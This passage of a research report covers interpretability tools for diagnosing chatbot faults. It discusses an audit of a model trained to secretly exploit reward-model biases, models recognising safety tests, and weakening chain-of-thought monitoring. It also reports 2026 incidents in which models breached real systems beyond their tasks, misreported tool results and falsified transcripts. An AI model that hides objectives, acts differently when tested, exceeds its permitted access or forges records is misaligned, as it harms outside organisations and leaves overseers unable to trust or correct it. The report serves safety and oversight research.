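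Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the taboo model's activation on the same text and gave the NLA the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their test models, and training the NLA on such differences improved the results on taboo models it had not trained on. A developer could use the same method to look for what changed after an update. That would be harder because an ordinary update changes far more than the one main thing a taboo model learns.

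*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid training a verbalizer from scratch for each new model. It uses one language model, the verbalizer, to describe activations from several others. An adapter translates each model's activations into inputs the verbalizer can read, and the first stage of training changes only the adapter. If this works well on frontier models, a developer could reuse most of an expensive verbalizer from one generation of models to the next.

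Old findings, like old tools, need to be checked on each new model. The "misaligned persona" feature was found in one SAE for GPT-4o, and a later model may not have a single feature with the same effect. A company that has built an alarm or a training method around a feature has to find the equivalent in each new model and repeat the causal tests.

### Who can look inside

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, including companies that pay for API access, receive the model's text but not its activations, weights or training data. An outsider could have noticed that Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, but could not have read the activations or found the mistranslated training examples.

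In November 2026 OpenAI gave some outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after the company's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

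Goodfire's part is the most relevant to improving chatbots. According to OpenAI's text, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

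OpenAI says it will share model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and let assessors talk to its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Anthropic used checkpoints and training data to trace the Russian answers, so Goodfire could in principle do the same kind of investigation. But the list covers the whole programme, and Goodfire may not receive everything on it.

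Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any removals limit its conclusions.

Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,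 and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will mainly report to the people whose models it examines, so this is a fair objection to treating it as an independent check on OpenAI. The objection matters less for improving a chatbot, because a diagnosis is useful only when the people who train the model act on it.

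OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, which counts Anthropic among its investors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

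Academics without such an agreement can work on open models. Goodfire has released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several NLAs for open models, and anyone can try the NLAs on a public website. For most of these models, the developer has published the weights but not the training data, so researchers can find a feature behind a fault but can't trace it to the training examples that produced it.

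Olmo 3 is an exception. Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes it, publishes the training recipes, the intermediate checkpoints and Dolci, the preference data described earlier. As with Llama-3.1-8B, training on Dolci made Olmo more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to examples in which the preferred answer complied with such a request. Goodfire could then alter those examples and compare the results with Ai2's official checkpoints.

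The same analysis found a change that nobody would have written a test for. Preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This fault is minor, but a serious one could be just as unexpected. Only the developer and its chosen partners can run this kind of analysis on Claude or ChatGPT.

### Whether findings on small models carry over

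How much academics can contribute depends on whether small open models work like the chatbots people use. Persona features and some of the J-space results have appeared in both, and the basic method for building an NLA works on models from Qwen3-8B to Opus 4.6.

The details carry over less well between models. Subtracting GPT-4o's main persona feature reduced misalignment, but the strongest persona features in some open models could not be used to correct it. The Polish models that Brzezinka tested almost never declined to answer, so a researcher who had studied only those models would not have found an equivalent of Haiku's default of declining.

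Findings don't always carry over, even between models from the same company. The replacement that changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5's couplet had no effect in Opus 4.6. The mechanism may be the same but at a different layer, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller model.

Small models can also make a tool look worse than it is. The outside NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, though it was also trained on much less data. Results like these are not a good reason to reject NLAs for frontier models. Similarly, a probe with few false alarms on Llama may not have few on Gemini.

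Some faults may hardly exist in small models. A model has to be fairly capable before it can recognise an elaborate safety test from slight clues, or replace a tool's result with its own calculation without saying so. Researchers therefore often train a small model to show the fault, as with the taboo models. A fault planted in a short round of fine-tuning is probably easier to find than one that emerged over months of ordinary training, so success on planted faults is only weak evidence that a tool will work on natural ones.

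Large open models allow a better test, because researchers could apply the same tool to several sizes of one model family, up to hundreds of billions of weights, and measure which results change with size. Goodfire's work on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that the engineering is manageable, though it took a specialised company to do it.

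## How the cases compare with each other and with ordinary methods

The following table compares the main cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It counts only interventions on a model's activations as causal tests.

| Behaviour and model | Tool | Causal test | Repair it suggests | Documented change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs | Turning known-answer features up or down changed the answers | Train on obscure facts about famous people | None |
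| Replies in the wrong language, early Claude Opus 4.6 | NLA, SAE | None reported | Correct the mistranslated training examples | None, though the system card mentions the fault only in earlier versions |
| Misreported tool result, Opus 4.6 | SAE, NLA, attribution graph | None reported | Reward accurate reports of tool results | None |
| Repeated wrong answers, Opus 4.6 | Attribution graph, NLA | None reported | Correct the wrong labels | None, though the fault was rarer in a later model |
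| Broad misalignment, experimental GPT-4o | SAE | Steering caused it and reduced it | Train briefly on good answers | Not a product |
| Undue agreement, experimental OpenAI model | SAE with attribution | Steering a good model caused it | Unclear | Not a product |
| Recognising tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Steering, SAE, NLA, J-lens | Weakening awareness increased some misbehaviour | Make the tests more realistic | None to the model, but Anthropic's audits now measure awareness |
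| Requests for cyberattacks, Gemini | Probe | Not needed for a filter | Filter the requests | Yes |
| Requests for help with weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe | Not needed for a filter | Filter the exchanges | Anthropic tried the filter on a month of real traffic |

Google's misuse filter is the clearest change for users, apart from Golden Gate Claude, which was a one-day demonstration. The filter uses a probe, which explains less than the other tools. Attribution graphs and NLAs explained faults in Claude much more fully, but Anthropic hasn't documented any repair to the model that resulted from them.

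The lack of a reported repair is weak evidence that none happened, because a company that finds mistranslated examples in its training data will probably fix them and has little reason to announce it. Companies also choose which investigations to publish, so the table probably leaves out many that produced nothing useful. One of the few published success rates comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who got a satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

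The most thorough causal tests have mostly been done on models that nobody uses. OpenAI could steer its experimental models towards and away from misalignment because it had created the fault itself and had a version without it for comparison. For two of the three faults in Opus 4.6, the best evidence was in the training data.

Nearly all the suggested repairs are ordinary ones, such as new examples, different rewards or better tests. A developer who reached the same diagnosis without interpretability would make the same repair. Interpretability therefore helps with these repairs only if it makes the diagnosis faster or more accurate.

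### Reading outputs, questioning the model and retraining

Ordinary methods first detected most of these faults. The Russian answers and the repeated 48s appeared in the transcripts, and automated audits found the misreported tool results. The main exception is a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested, which doesn't appear in the text.

OpenAI also uses text alone to find faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT caused this and group the faults they find into themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

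In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant, wrote code that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited hours for work that ChatGPT couldn't do. In a third, ChatGPT ended almost every message for eight turns with the same offer of further help, though any one of those offers would have looked harmless in a test.

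The method also detected known differences between models from their conversations, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, so the method should improve as models do.

The method is less suited to faults that please the user. Someone who enjoys being flattered may leave the conversation in a better mood, so the method could easily miss the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It also doesn't trace faults to their causes in training. The judge can identify that ChatGPT should have asked about the rows, but not which examples or rewards taught it to guess.

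Asking the model what caused its behaviour is unreliable, as Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic showed. Changing the prompt and observing the result works better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking for a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. It sees little difference between designing such an edit well and designing a good intervention on activations, since both test a prediction about what drives the behaviour. Replacing vodka with champagne was a test of this kind, and anyone with access to the chatbot could have run it.

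A developer can also retrain a model without diagnosing the problem. This worked for OpenAI's misaligned models, which recovered after training on 120 good examples. It would have been riskier for the language switching, because the mistranslated examples could have stayed in the data and caused the same problem in the next model. Nanda and colleagues accept that better data or further fine-tuning is often enough. They consider a model's awareness of being tested an exception, because it is very hard to write scenarios that a capable model will keep mistaking for real use.

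### An audit with a known answer

Real faults seldom show whether internal evidence is better than a search of the training data, because people rarely investigate the same fault with both methods. Anthropic compared the two methods on the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, which had been trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training had taught it to secretly exploit 47 of them, so it put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions.

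Anthropic first used this model in a 2025 exercise for human investigators. One group trained it, and four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data without knowing what was wrong. After an open-ended investigation, the teams were told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Three teams uncovered the hidden objective, with methods including SAEs and prompts meant to provoke the behaviour.

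Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the investigator. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original study. In each run, the agent questioned the target model, used whichever other tools the researchers allowed, and submitted a report. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To succeed, a report had to show that the target had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

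The results depended heavily on which training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded in under 3% of runs | Succeeded in 12–15% of runs |
| Pretraining data only | Did well | No improvement |
| Pretraining and post-training data | Did worse than with pretraining data only | Improved |

SAEs, which had no feature for the general idea of exploiting a reward model, did not reliably help in any of these conditions. In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs mainly helped the agent connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

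When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for a term like "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It was less successful when it could also search the post-training data, because it treated post-training as the likely source of misalignment and spent most of its time looking there. A better search strategy might have helped as much as an interpretability tool.

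A developer normally has its own training data, so the results obtained without that data apply better to someone auditing an open model whose training data is private. Anthropic argues that these results matter to developers too, because the examples behind a real fault may be extremely rare, or the fault may not come from specific examples. The invented documents were also unusually easy to find because they discussed reward models by name, whereas a mistranslated Russian conversation contains nothing that identifies it as a mistake.

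An NLA success rate of 12 to 15 percent is more useful than it sounds if a developer can repeat the audit. If runs were independent and each succeeded 13 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 75\%$$

At 3 percent per run, it would be about 26 percent. The developer would still have to recognise the right report among several wrong ones, without a grader that had been given the answer.

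In the audit, the NLA also had some help that a real investigation would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed it at the layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model biases, but someone looking for an unknown motive wouldn't know which layer to choose. They also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rubric undervalued it, and checked the new one against 22 reports they had graded by hand. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and treats the results with caution.

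### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

SAEs have also disappointed in comparisons other than the audit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and then gave them a lower priority, partly because they compared poorly with simpler methods.

Nanda and colleagues tested probes that use a few SAE features, whereas an ordinary probe uses all the numbers in an activation. The SAE probes are easier to interpret, and the team expected them to depend less on accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on unfamiliar data. The team reports that this expectation was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor when the team tried to use SAEs to make a model forget particular knowledge.

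They blame part of the wasted effort on how they measured progress. For months they improved the trade-off between how accurately an SAE rebuilds an activation and how few features it uses. But they could not tell what a given improvement meant for any practical task, so they learned little about whether SAEs were useful.

Other researchers have also found that results depend on the baseline. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, some studies report that classifiers built from SAE features beat those built from activations. In one comparison, the advantage shrank when researchers gave the ordinary probe attention weights so it too could use the whole text.

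The survey also describes a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A simple difference between average activations, the method behind persona vectors, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same difference computed on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

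SAE features didn't do best on Claude Sonnet 4.5 either. Nanda and colleagues point out that a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts was most effective at weakening the model's awareness of being tested.

These comparisons all start with a known target, such as a language or awareness of being tested, for which a developer can write examples. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's researchers would have struggled to write contrasting prompts for a "misaligned persona" before they knew that bad advice about cars had strengthened one. DeepMind's team agrees, and still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model.

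### Full understanding or immediate use

Researchers disagree about how far these results should change the aims of the field. For years, its main aim was to reverse-engineer a whole network by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how the parts combine. On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing this aim directly. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges methods by whether they help solve those problems.

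Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Progress towards complete understanding had disappointed them, both in their own work and in other people's. SAEs still leave out part of every activation, with no sign that this error will disappear. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes causal tests hard to interpret. Models now often use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which are far harder to analyse than a single token. These models also show more interesting faults, so researchers can study real problems without waiting for a complete theory.

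The team bases each project on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, if the goal is to keep future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to try to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

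Their main example is steering Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware that it is being tested. They describe the unsteered model as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this, since recognising a test may just have reminded the model of its principles. The example supports their narrower claim that researchers can get useful results from model internals they only partly understand.

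The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim. It argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match the model's computation more rigorously, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. The case of the misreported tool result supports this argument, because an attribution graph, which traces part of the mechanism, pointed to a more innocent explanation than the deception first suspected.

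Goodfire is even more optimistic, claiming that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights (discussed in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). If that holds up, DeepMind's doubts about reverse engineering will look premature. But Goodfire bases its figures on preliminary audits, and its one graph for a trillion-weight model covers a hand-picked part of the model.

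Much of the disagreement is about how much time is available. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and thinks it reasonably likely that very advanced AI will arrive within two to five years. Someone who expects more time can justify a slower programme. Nanda and colleagues reply that even long projects make faster progress when researchers regularly test them on real tasks. They would let reverse engineering continue, but judge it by the same practical results as everything else.

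A method can do well on a proxy task and still fail in practice. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie the model had planned more carefully. A developer who has no understanding of why the detector works may not notice the problem until it fails.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team had long concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't express in words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic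 research into how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with Anthropic's growing needs than with disappointment. The company has to explain misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. He also fears that methods that rely on a model's text will become less effective.

The two laboratories' decisions show where experienced researchers expect results, but they aren't evidence that the new approach works better. Much of the practical work also depends on tools from the older programme. For example, researchers developed SAEs and attribution graphs to decompose networks, and later used them to investigate faults in Opus 4.6.

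### Reasoning that newer models leave unwritten

Interpretability could compare more favourably with ordinary methods in future, because one of the best of them, reading a chatbot's chain of thought, may be getting weaker. The chain of thought is reasoning that many chatbots write out before they answer, and a developer or another model can read it for signs of trouble. This works best when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.

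Suppose a task takes 12 steps and a model can do at most three of them internally before it has to write down a result. Its text will contain at least three intermediate results that a monitor can check. A model that can do all 12 steps internally can write just the answer, so the monitor may have no intermediate results to check even if the model is honest.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

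*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and the company didn't intend this. The Information had reported that a new technique for improving performance might have made the model's thinking less transparent, but OpenAI disputes this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that he expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

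When models write out less of their reasoning, interpretability tools become more valuable only if they can recover the unwritten part, and the evidence for that is mixed so far. NLAs and the J-lens can detect that Opus 4.6 recognises a test when its output doesn't mention it, but this mostly requires finding one persistent idea. Following an unwritten argument step by step is harder, and Hu and Greenblatt's tests on mathematics problems gave little evidence that NLAs can do it.

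An interpretability tool that misses many faults can still help a developer if it catches some that the text monitor misses. If each misses 30 percent of faults independently, together they miss only 9 percent, but if both miss the same 30 percent, the second tool adds nothing. Henry quotes Nanda making this argument for interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Nobody has published a figure for how often the two kinds of monitor miss the same faults in models that write little of their reasoning.

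### Internal evidence in the 2026 security inquiries

Several security incidents in 2026 gave the companies a more urgent reason to find out why a model had acted as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

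Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three, and the company found the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Activations would have been little help at this stage because the company was looking for actions, which transcripts record.

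Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is about a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

Lindsey says that his team invested significantly in such inquiries, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. The answer affects what needs fixing. If the model represented the systems it entered as part of a simulation, that representation was wrong, and properly isolating the test would have prevented the harm. If it represented them as real and continued anyway, its training also needs to change.

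The model's written reasoning may not settle this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The faults were a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for the conclusion that suits it. A model with the second fault might write that a system is surely simulated because that would let it finish the task, so an independent reading of its activations would be valuable. Anthropic published this diagnosis in August, before either of the detailed assessments, and had described both faults in earlier system cards. The faults were therefore already known, though the later assessments could clarify how they had operated.

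The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face appears to have had no such evidence. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions activations or interpretability. METR couldn't even question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

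This left the investigators relying on text that the agents had tried to change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it found were small, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Saved activations would have given the investigators a record that didn't depend on what the agents wrote, though keeping every activation from so many long runs would be impractical.

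Even in this case, an ordinary method might have prevented the damage. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running at the time.
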